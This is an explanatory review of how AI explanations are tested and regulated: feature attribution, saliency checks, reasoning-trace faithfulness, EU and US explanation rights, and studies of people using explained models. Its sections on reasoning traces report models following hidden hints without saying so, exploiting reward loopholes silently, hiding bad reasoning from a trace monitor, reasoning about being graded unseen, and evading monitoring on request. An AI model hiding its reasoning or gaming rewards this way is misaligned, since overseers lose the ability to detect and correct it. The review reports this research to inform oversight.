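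In May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method for describing a model's internal numbers in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model turns a list of these numbers into text, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with the method, compared with less than 3 percent without it. The descriptions can be false, and sometimes mention phrases that were never in the conversation. Researchers can check for such phrases in the original text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is harder to catch.

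Some researchers now think single neurons are easier to understand than most people assumed. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued this in a long essay, citing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cars and cats, apparently because both contain a V shape. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings.

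In November, Goodfire followed with measurements from an open-weight model with 35 billion weights (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). When the researchers switched off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. These measurements make the idea more than a hunch, at least for this model. But a description of every neuron would still not explain an answer that depends on thousands of them at once.

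The largest teams have lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's researchers turned from fully reverse-engineering models to more practical problems in 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). On December 3, 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from breaking a whole model into understandable parts to monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and finding its causes.

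## Are these explanations true to the model?

Suppose the bank tells the applicant who has neither a job nor savings that it refused her because she has no savings. She would probably believe it, since most people expect a bank to care about savings. But savings would have raised her score only from 20 to 30, and the bank would still have refused her. The explanation is *plausible*, meaning that it is convincing, but it isn't *faithful*, because it misreports what *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls "the causal factors that produced an output".

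A faithful explanation can also sound absurd. LIME showed that a program was using the word "Posting" in the headers to identify posts about atheism. Anyone who judged explanations by how sensible they seemed would have preferred a false one that cited religious vocabulary.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link to what the model predicts but help it correct another input. For example, a model that detects fever from skin temperature might adjust downward for a warm room. An explanation that listed room temperature as important would be true to the model, but a doctor who concluded from it that warm rooms prevent fever would be wrong.

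### Testing without knowing the true reason

Nobody can look up the true reason for a large network's prediction, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They can change the factor an explanation names and see whether the output changes. If the bank's letter gives a lack of savings as the reason for refusal, an examiner can submit a copy of the application with savings added. The model still refuses it, so that explanation fails the test. A copy with a job added scores 50, so a letter giving the lack of a job as the reason would pass.

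Researchers can also plant a cause, such as a hint in an exam question, and check whether the explanation mentions it. They then know what the explanation should include, but only for the kinds of cause they think to plant.

A cruder check is to replace the model and see whether the explanation changes. The two banks in the earlier example ran the same program on different records. Compared with someone who has a job and savings, the applicant with neither gets Shapley values of −40 for the job and −20 for savings at the first bank, and −20 and −40 at the second. She would learn nothing about either model from a method that gave the same figures for both banks.

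### The sanity checks of 2018

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps are true to the model. These maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered when a network classified an image. The researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of their training labels but could only guess on new images, so a good map should look different for them than for networks trained on the correct labels.

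Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model. GradCAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

Integrated Gradients, a relative of SHAP, still showed an outline of the bird in the photograph after the researchers had randomised many layers, so a person might have accepted the map. But the map's positive and negative signs had become meaningless. Once the top layers were random, the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative had almost no correlation with the original ranking.

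*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the data. On specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore pass on another. Passing is also weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

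### What data scientists do when methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists whose jobs included explaining models. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said that the methods often disagreed. They cared mainly about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

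The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, with seven inputs for each. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news text, most pairs had the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. Both the strongest and the weakest agreement occurred on images. LIME and SHAP ranked regions of a picture almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods' rankings of its pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

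The methods usually disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. This disagreement doesn't show that any method is wrong. As with the loan model, two attributions can differ because they correctly measure different things, and a data scientist who doesn't know what each method measures will have trouble choosing between them.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67 percent of disagreements that involved it, and one of the gradient methods in only 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, and would have kept the "Posting" fault hidden.

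This paper is good evidence that the field had no standard practice for resolving disagreements in 2022. Of the 14 practitioners, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two tried to measure faithfulness. People often cite the paper for its finding that 86 percent of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or don't know how to, but the percentage means little with such a small sample.

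### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, asked whether a better choice of method could solve the problem. They started from what a user wants to know, such as whether a higher income would raise her score. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, so the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the comparison.
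- The method is *linear*. If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on its own effect.
- The model belongs to a flexible class, which can follow any pattern near the applicant and a different one further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
- Inputs can take many values, and some of the comparison cases lie outside the range of changes the user has in mind.

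SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose an applicant earns £20,000 and wants to know whether another £5,000 would help. Two banks have models that use only income, and both explain her score by comparing her with someone who earns £40,000.

| Income | £20,000 | £25,000 | £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at bank A | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Score at bank B | 30 | 25 | 60 |

Income is the only input, so any complete method must assign it the whole gap, 30 − 60 = −30, at both banks. The raise would help the applicant at bank A and hurt her at bank B, but she can't tell from −30 which kind of bank she is dealing with. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the flexible class has both.

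They state the consequence as a limit on any rule for guessing the model's behaviour from the attribution:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the applicant's rule has a sensitivity of at least 80 percent, meaning it has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting any model in which a raise would hurt her. Then for some models in which a raise would help her, the rule gives a false alarm at least 80 percent of the time, so in the worst case it does no better than flipping a weighted coin.

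The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might work better on the models that companies train. The researchers tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case in question, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

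The theorems do not rule out every method. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. The plain gradient is reliable for very small changes to the input. Otherwise, people can test the model directly by changing the input and looking at the new output.

For one input, this can take only a few tries. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5 percent can change the output by 1 percent, in a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. By the researchers' formula, each random try has a 2 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 40 percent chance of revealing the effect, so five tries have a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 percent chance. The number of tries needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs, and the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 for ten inputs together. That is still practical for a computer, but not for an applicant who can't query the bank's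 model.

### When the explainer and the recipient are opponents

Someone can also deliberately build a model that misleads explanation methods. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a bank can steer an explanation in its favor without building such a model. A refused applicant may want to show that the decision was discriminatory, and the bank would rather she couldn't. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model. Each choice can change the explanation, and the bank can defend all of them as reasonable.

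One study found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 inputs. All of them are true of the model, so the bank can pick the most convenient. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one kind of model worked for another, even for applicants to whom both models gave the same answer. In another test, on breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model that was right 96 percent of the time were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

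Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so an outside examiner can't show that the bank chose the wrong one. An examiner who is allowed to query the model can check whether the explanation is consistent with it, but they argue that she would do better to use that access to test the model directly for discrimination and ignore the explanation. This seems right for an examiner with enough access and time, but it doesn't help the applicant, who has neither.

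People who use these methods for debugging can reply that an engineer has no reason to fool herself. She can treat the explanation as a clue, delete "Posting" from a few messages, and see whether the program's output changes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods are useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where everyone wants the same thing.

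The reply is good as long as the engineer actually checks. Shared interests remove the motive to mislead, but not the errors. The data scientists who chose explanations by intuition weren't trying to deceive anybody, and a saliency map that doesn't depend on the model's weights can't reveal a fault in those weights.

### Hidden hints and reasoning traces

Researchers usually test a language model's explanations by introducing a known influence on its answers. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then measure how often the reasoning trace mentions the hint when the model switches to the hinted answer. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the trace mentions it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25 percent. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter version that uses wrong hints on open-ended questions the model otherwise answers correctly, so the model is unlikely to give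 the hinted answer by chance.

The best-known measurement is a 2025 Anthropic study that used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not a sign of honesty.

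Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate at which they mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Overall, models were least likely to mention the hint when it was the user's opinion (53.9 percent) or an earlier answer attributed to the model itself (35.5 percent).

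These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing Young's figures with Anthropic's.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and varied how hard the hint was to use. A simple hint stated the answer in a label beside the question. A complex hint required a calculation, such as finding the remainder when 7 × 13 is divided by 4, which is 3 and so points to option C. The hints in the study were harder than this example. A model that can't do the calculation silently has to write it down to use the hint.

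All 11 models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. The researchers measured how often each model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it would have given that answer anyway. For simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the excess was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always mentioned them.

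Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models were unable to use the complex hints silently or were less likely to follow a hint once they had reasoned about it. For closed models such as GPT-5.5, outsiders also generally see only a summary of the trace, which may leave out a hint that appears in the full trace.

Planted hints are artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked for failures without them. In one case, a prompt asked for an alternative history that contradicted President Woodrow Wilson's real neutrality, but the model's knowledge of the real Wilson overrode the request. In 27 of 30 traces, the model wrote nothing about how it would portray him, and in the other three it stated his neutrality as a fact. The researchers also gave a system that explains such behaviour tools for inspecting the model's internal computation. On a small reasoning model, its explanations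 were no better with these tools than with the transcript alone.

### Does training make traces more faithful?

The evidence is mixed, partly because training changes both how often a model follows hints and how often it mentions them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts Anthropic's experiments, in which rewarding a model for correct answers made its traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When the training environment contained a loophole that earned rewards without solving the task, models learned to use it but mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

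Ai2's published checkpoints let Dhoot and colleagues follow the process more closely in Olmo 3. They added a simple hint to 100 difficult questions that every version could usually answer.

| Stage of training | Followed the hint | Left it out of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked examples | Most often | Least often |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Less often | More often |
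| Rewards for correct answers | Less often still | About the same |

After the first of these stages, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it was giving in. After training on pairs of answers, it more often constructed an argument for the hinted answer and presented it as its own. The model became harder to mislead, but less open about having been misled. These results cover one model and one kind of hint, so other models may well develop differently.

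Other researchers edit or shorten the trace and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after they cut the second half, the answer didn't depend on that half. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept writing long after they had reached an answer. Results conflict on how training affects the link between trace and answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises research in which later training weakened the link, while the research in *One Faithful Pass* found stronger links in models trained specifically to reason. Both findings could be true, since the tasks differ and models depend more on what they write when problems are harder.

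Developers can also train for faithfulness directly, and *CRoS* reports a reward that improved both faithfulness and accuracy. But training can make explanations less faithful too. Dhoot and colleagues cite experiments in which, after a model was trained against a monitor that read its traces, the bad reasoning disappeared from the traces but the behaviour continued.

### What an unfaithful trace can still show

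A trace that leaves something out isn't necessarily false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly treats incomplete traces as unfaithful, because no short text could describe everything a large network computes. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. Allowing more computing per question raised mentions of the hint to as much as 90 percent in some settings. The researchers also found that a hint could change the answer by changing the written reasoning, even when the trace never mentioned the hint.

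This criticism of the test is fair, but an omission can still matter a lot. If a model scores a loan application lower because of the applicant's name but writes only three true sentences about her income, the trace omits the reason she cares about.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recommend that people check a trace before treating it as a sufficient explanation, and that anyone who relies on one report how faithful it is. They still favour using traces to communicate and to monitor models. Monitoring can work with an incomplete account, as long as signs of trouble appear often enough for someone to catch them.

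The results with simple and complex hints suggest that traces are likely to be more useful to a company watching for dangerous behaviour than to a person who suspects discrimination. A plan to get around a security system takes many steps, so a model will probably have to write some of them down. A prejudice about a name takes no calculation and can easily affect the answer without appearing in the trace.

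Even that advantage may shrink as models improve. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes reasons about being graded without putting it into words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that when testers asked models to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to Astra having more control over what it writes on simple tasks and needing fewer written steps to solve a problem. Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require.

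## What explanation can a person demand, and does it help them?

The applicant the bank refused can't test its model, so she depends on what the law requires the bank to tell her. In the European Union, her main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation.

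### The argument over the GDPR

The disagreement over whether people have a right to an explanation began with where the GDPR mentions one. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, she can still contest it, give her point of view and ask for a human to step in. The article doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law and creates no duty by itself. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

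Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, told machine-learning researchers that the EU's new data protection law would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contained no such right. They pointed out that lawmakers had discussed putting this right in the binding articles but left it in a non-binding recital. They read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general, not why it refused a particular person.

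Selbst and Powles (2017) thought this too narrow. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, they argued that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can use it, for instance to contest a decision. In the loan example, if the bank owes people only a general description, it can send every applicant the same letter telling them that it scores them on employment and savings.

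### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled most of this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind CK's score. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told her. It had given her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that she couldn't tell from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that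 the agency had done enough.

When CK challenged the city's decision, the next judge noticed something worse. The information the agency had sent CK showed her as having very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal apparently showed that she couldn't be trusted with €10 a month. The judge appointed an expert, who listed what she should get:

- the personal data the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
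- the value it gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The judge asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

The Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's, was that a right to contest a decision doesn't protect people much if they have to use it before they understand the reasons for the decision.

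The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data the company used and how. The company has this duty even if its model is complicated, and it can't meet it just by sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Austrian judge might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how much the result would have changed with different data.

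This seems right for most people, but a formula can be very useful to a lawyer or a consumer group helping them. Under the ruling, the formula alone isn't enough, but a company can still send it along with a plain explanation.

The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The Court held that the agency must explain why the real profile differed from the one it had sent. But the Court did not require the agency to give CK the means to check that explanation herself, so she would still need a regulator or a judge to check it.

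### Who gets to see the trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR forbids such a rule. The regulator or court must decide each case individually and can't leave the person with no information at all.

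This is a sensible compromise, since a judge can compare the secret formula with the plain explanation. But it works only for people who complain and persist. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK won her first case, and the dispute still had to go back to the court in Vienna.

The right also covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. An earlier ruling, SCHUFA, closed part of this gap. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from the credit agency and not just from the phone company. Changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

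### Article 86 of the AI Act

The *EU AI Act*, the EU's newer law on AI, covers decisions in which people take part. Under Article 86, someone can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right, so people will probably use it mainly when an employee made the final decision.

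Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but people probably can't do much with it yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, doesn't change Article 86 but delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk (Council of the EU, 2026). For lending and the other uses on the same list, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. A court might disagree because, as White & Case note, the delay covers only the chapter containing those rules.

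If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change in its design. A bank that kept its old scoring model unchanged could therefore argue that it never owed an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Enforcement also depends on national authorities, and several member states had yet to appoint those that will supervise certain AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

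### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

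The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains what counts as a reason in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how those factors relate to repaying a loan. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

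The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. They can compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Either way, the lender lists the factors on which she fell furthest below the average. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison can change the reasons given. The applicant with neither a job nor savings falls short only on the job when compared with people who only just pass, so the letter would give one reason. She falls short on both when compared with all applicants, so the letter could give two. Either letter would probably be lawful, although a job alone would have got her the loan.

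The duty is still in force, although the government has withdrawn much of its guidance on AI. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, as the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The agency's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) described the letters as a way to detect discrimination and to help people correct a lender's mistakes or improve their credit. In May 2025 the agency withdrew both notices, along with 65 other documents. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) states that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final, but also that the agency is limiting its enforcement to what statutes require.

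A rule from April 2026 changed Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, since July the regulation has no longer recognised disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Cooley doesn't list the duty to give reasons among the changes. Housing and consumer groups are challenging the rule in court (the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026)). If the rule survives, an applicant could still learn from a letter which factor counted against her, but she would find it harder to challenge a neutral-looking factor that mostly excludes one group.

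The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal regulator, has issued AI guidance for banks. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that the guidance does not address the risk that algorithms will refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

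Colorado is going further than the federal government. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, banks in the state must disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

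The applicant with neither a job nor savings could get quite different answers under these laws.

| Law | What the bank might have to tell her |
|---|---|
| GDPR | "We used your employment and savings. A permanent job would have got you the loan. Savings alone would not." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "A scoring system recommended refusal, and our loan officer followed it because you have no permanent job." |
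| Regulation B | "Employment status." |
| Colorado's law | "We used AI. Our records show no permanent job and no savings. Here is how to correct them." |

### What it means for an explanation to help

Researchers have tested explanations in many experiments, but readers often assume a different kind of benefit from the one measured. Suppose a loan officer answers 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from a model that is right on 80 of them. Here is what might happen if the model starts to explain its advice.

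| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts (of 80) | 70 | 75 |
| Wrong advice she accepts (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Total advice she accepts | 80 | 90 |
| Model's errors she catches | 10 | 5 |
| Her correct answers | 70 + 10 = 80 | 75 + 5 = 80 |

She trusts the model more, but her answers are no more accurate and she catches half as many of its errors. A company could report the increased trust as a success. None of these figures measure whether a refused borrower could get the decision changed, which is the benefit the Court of Justice had in mind.

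### Visible models and missed mistakes

Cynthia Rudin's proposal to use simple models that people can read assumes that readers will notice when something is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people in total, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021).

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. Another group had no model. The researchers chose models that gave the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from what people saw.

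People who saw the two-fact model's calculation were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its advice more closely than the others. People who saw a model's calculation were also worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake, such as overpricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In a later experiment, the researchers pointed out unusual features, and people corrected the model more.

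The experiment is good evidence that people can understand a model without supervising it well. It is weaker evidence against Rudin, because Rudin's examples involve specialists who spend months with a model and can change it, whereas the participants had a few minutes and no special knowledge of property prices.

### Are people and models better together?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* whether explanations help people and models do better together than either does alone. Earlier experiments had often used a model far more accurate than the participants, so participants could do well just by following its advice. This study used models about as accurate as people. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam.

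On the reviews, people with a model's help did better than either people or the model alone. But explanations added no benefit beyond seeing the model's answer and its confidence. Even explanations written by human experts made no clear difference. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, much as in the invented table above.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people did better with a model that explained its predictions than with no model, but not significantly better than with a model that gave predictions alone. A developer who only compares an explained model with no model could therefore credit the explanations with a benefit that comes from the predictions.

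Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They used standard deviations as the unit for differences, so that results from different tasks could be compared.

- People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64.
- People with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

A model can help people even when the two together do worse than the model alone. If people get 70 questions right, a model gets 85 and the two together get 80, the model has helped the people, but they have also overruled it too often. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

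These are averages over very different tasks, and the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's language models. Some explanations may work well in some settings, but nobody can assume that adding one will improve decisions.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Explanations might at least reveal when a model relies on the wrong thing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each case.

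Some cases came with a prediction from an ordinary model and others with a prediction from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which highlighted regions on the chest X-ray. Without a prediction from a model, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time.

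| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. The margin of error ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the recovery could be chance. The explanations may have helped, but the trial shows that they were not enough to protect patients from a biased model.

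The cases were written for the study, so clinicians may have taken less care than they would with real patients. The trial also tested only one kind of explanation. A highlighted patch of lung shows which part of the image influenced the prediction, but not how. A sentence stating that the patient's age had raised the prediction might have warned more clinicians.

### Explanations that make checking easier

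Explanations seem to work better when people can use them to check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from an AI. On hard mazes, people accepted wrong advice less often when the explanation made the route easy to check. The explanation didn't help when checking it took as much effort as solving the maze.

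Anyone can check a route through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit, but few decisions about people can be checked this way. A loan officer who reads that an applicant has no permanent job can't check whether she would have repaid the loan. The officer can check whether the record is right about her job, so an explanation may help staff catch wrong data even when it doesn't help them judge the prediction.

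Some designs slow people down instead. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some people had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, or wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who simply received it with an explanation, but they also liked these designs less. A company that chose a design by customer preference would therefore probably pick a less effective one.

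### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model listed its sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. This fits the maze experiments, since readers can check a source.

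In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra words didn't make the answers more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, based on its internal probabilities.

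A false explanation can also make a wrong answer more misleading. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people judged news headlines. When an AI wrongly called a headline true or false, it misled people more if it also gave deceptive reasons. Reasons that didn't follow logically were less convincing. The researchers had set the model up to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models do so. But a confident, false explanation can have the same effect without any intent to deceive.

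All these participants were using a model's advice. Someone who receives a refusal letter written by a language model has even less information, because she can't ask the model the same question again or see how it responds to other people.

### People on the receiving end

There is much less evidence about the people affected by decisions, and most of it measures how fair a decision seems. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people invented decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, with several kinds of explanation. They report that the kind of explanation made a difference mainly when the same person saw more than one. A refused applicant normally gets a single letter, so has nothing to compare it with.

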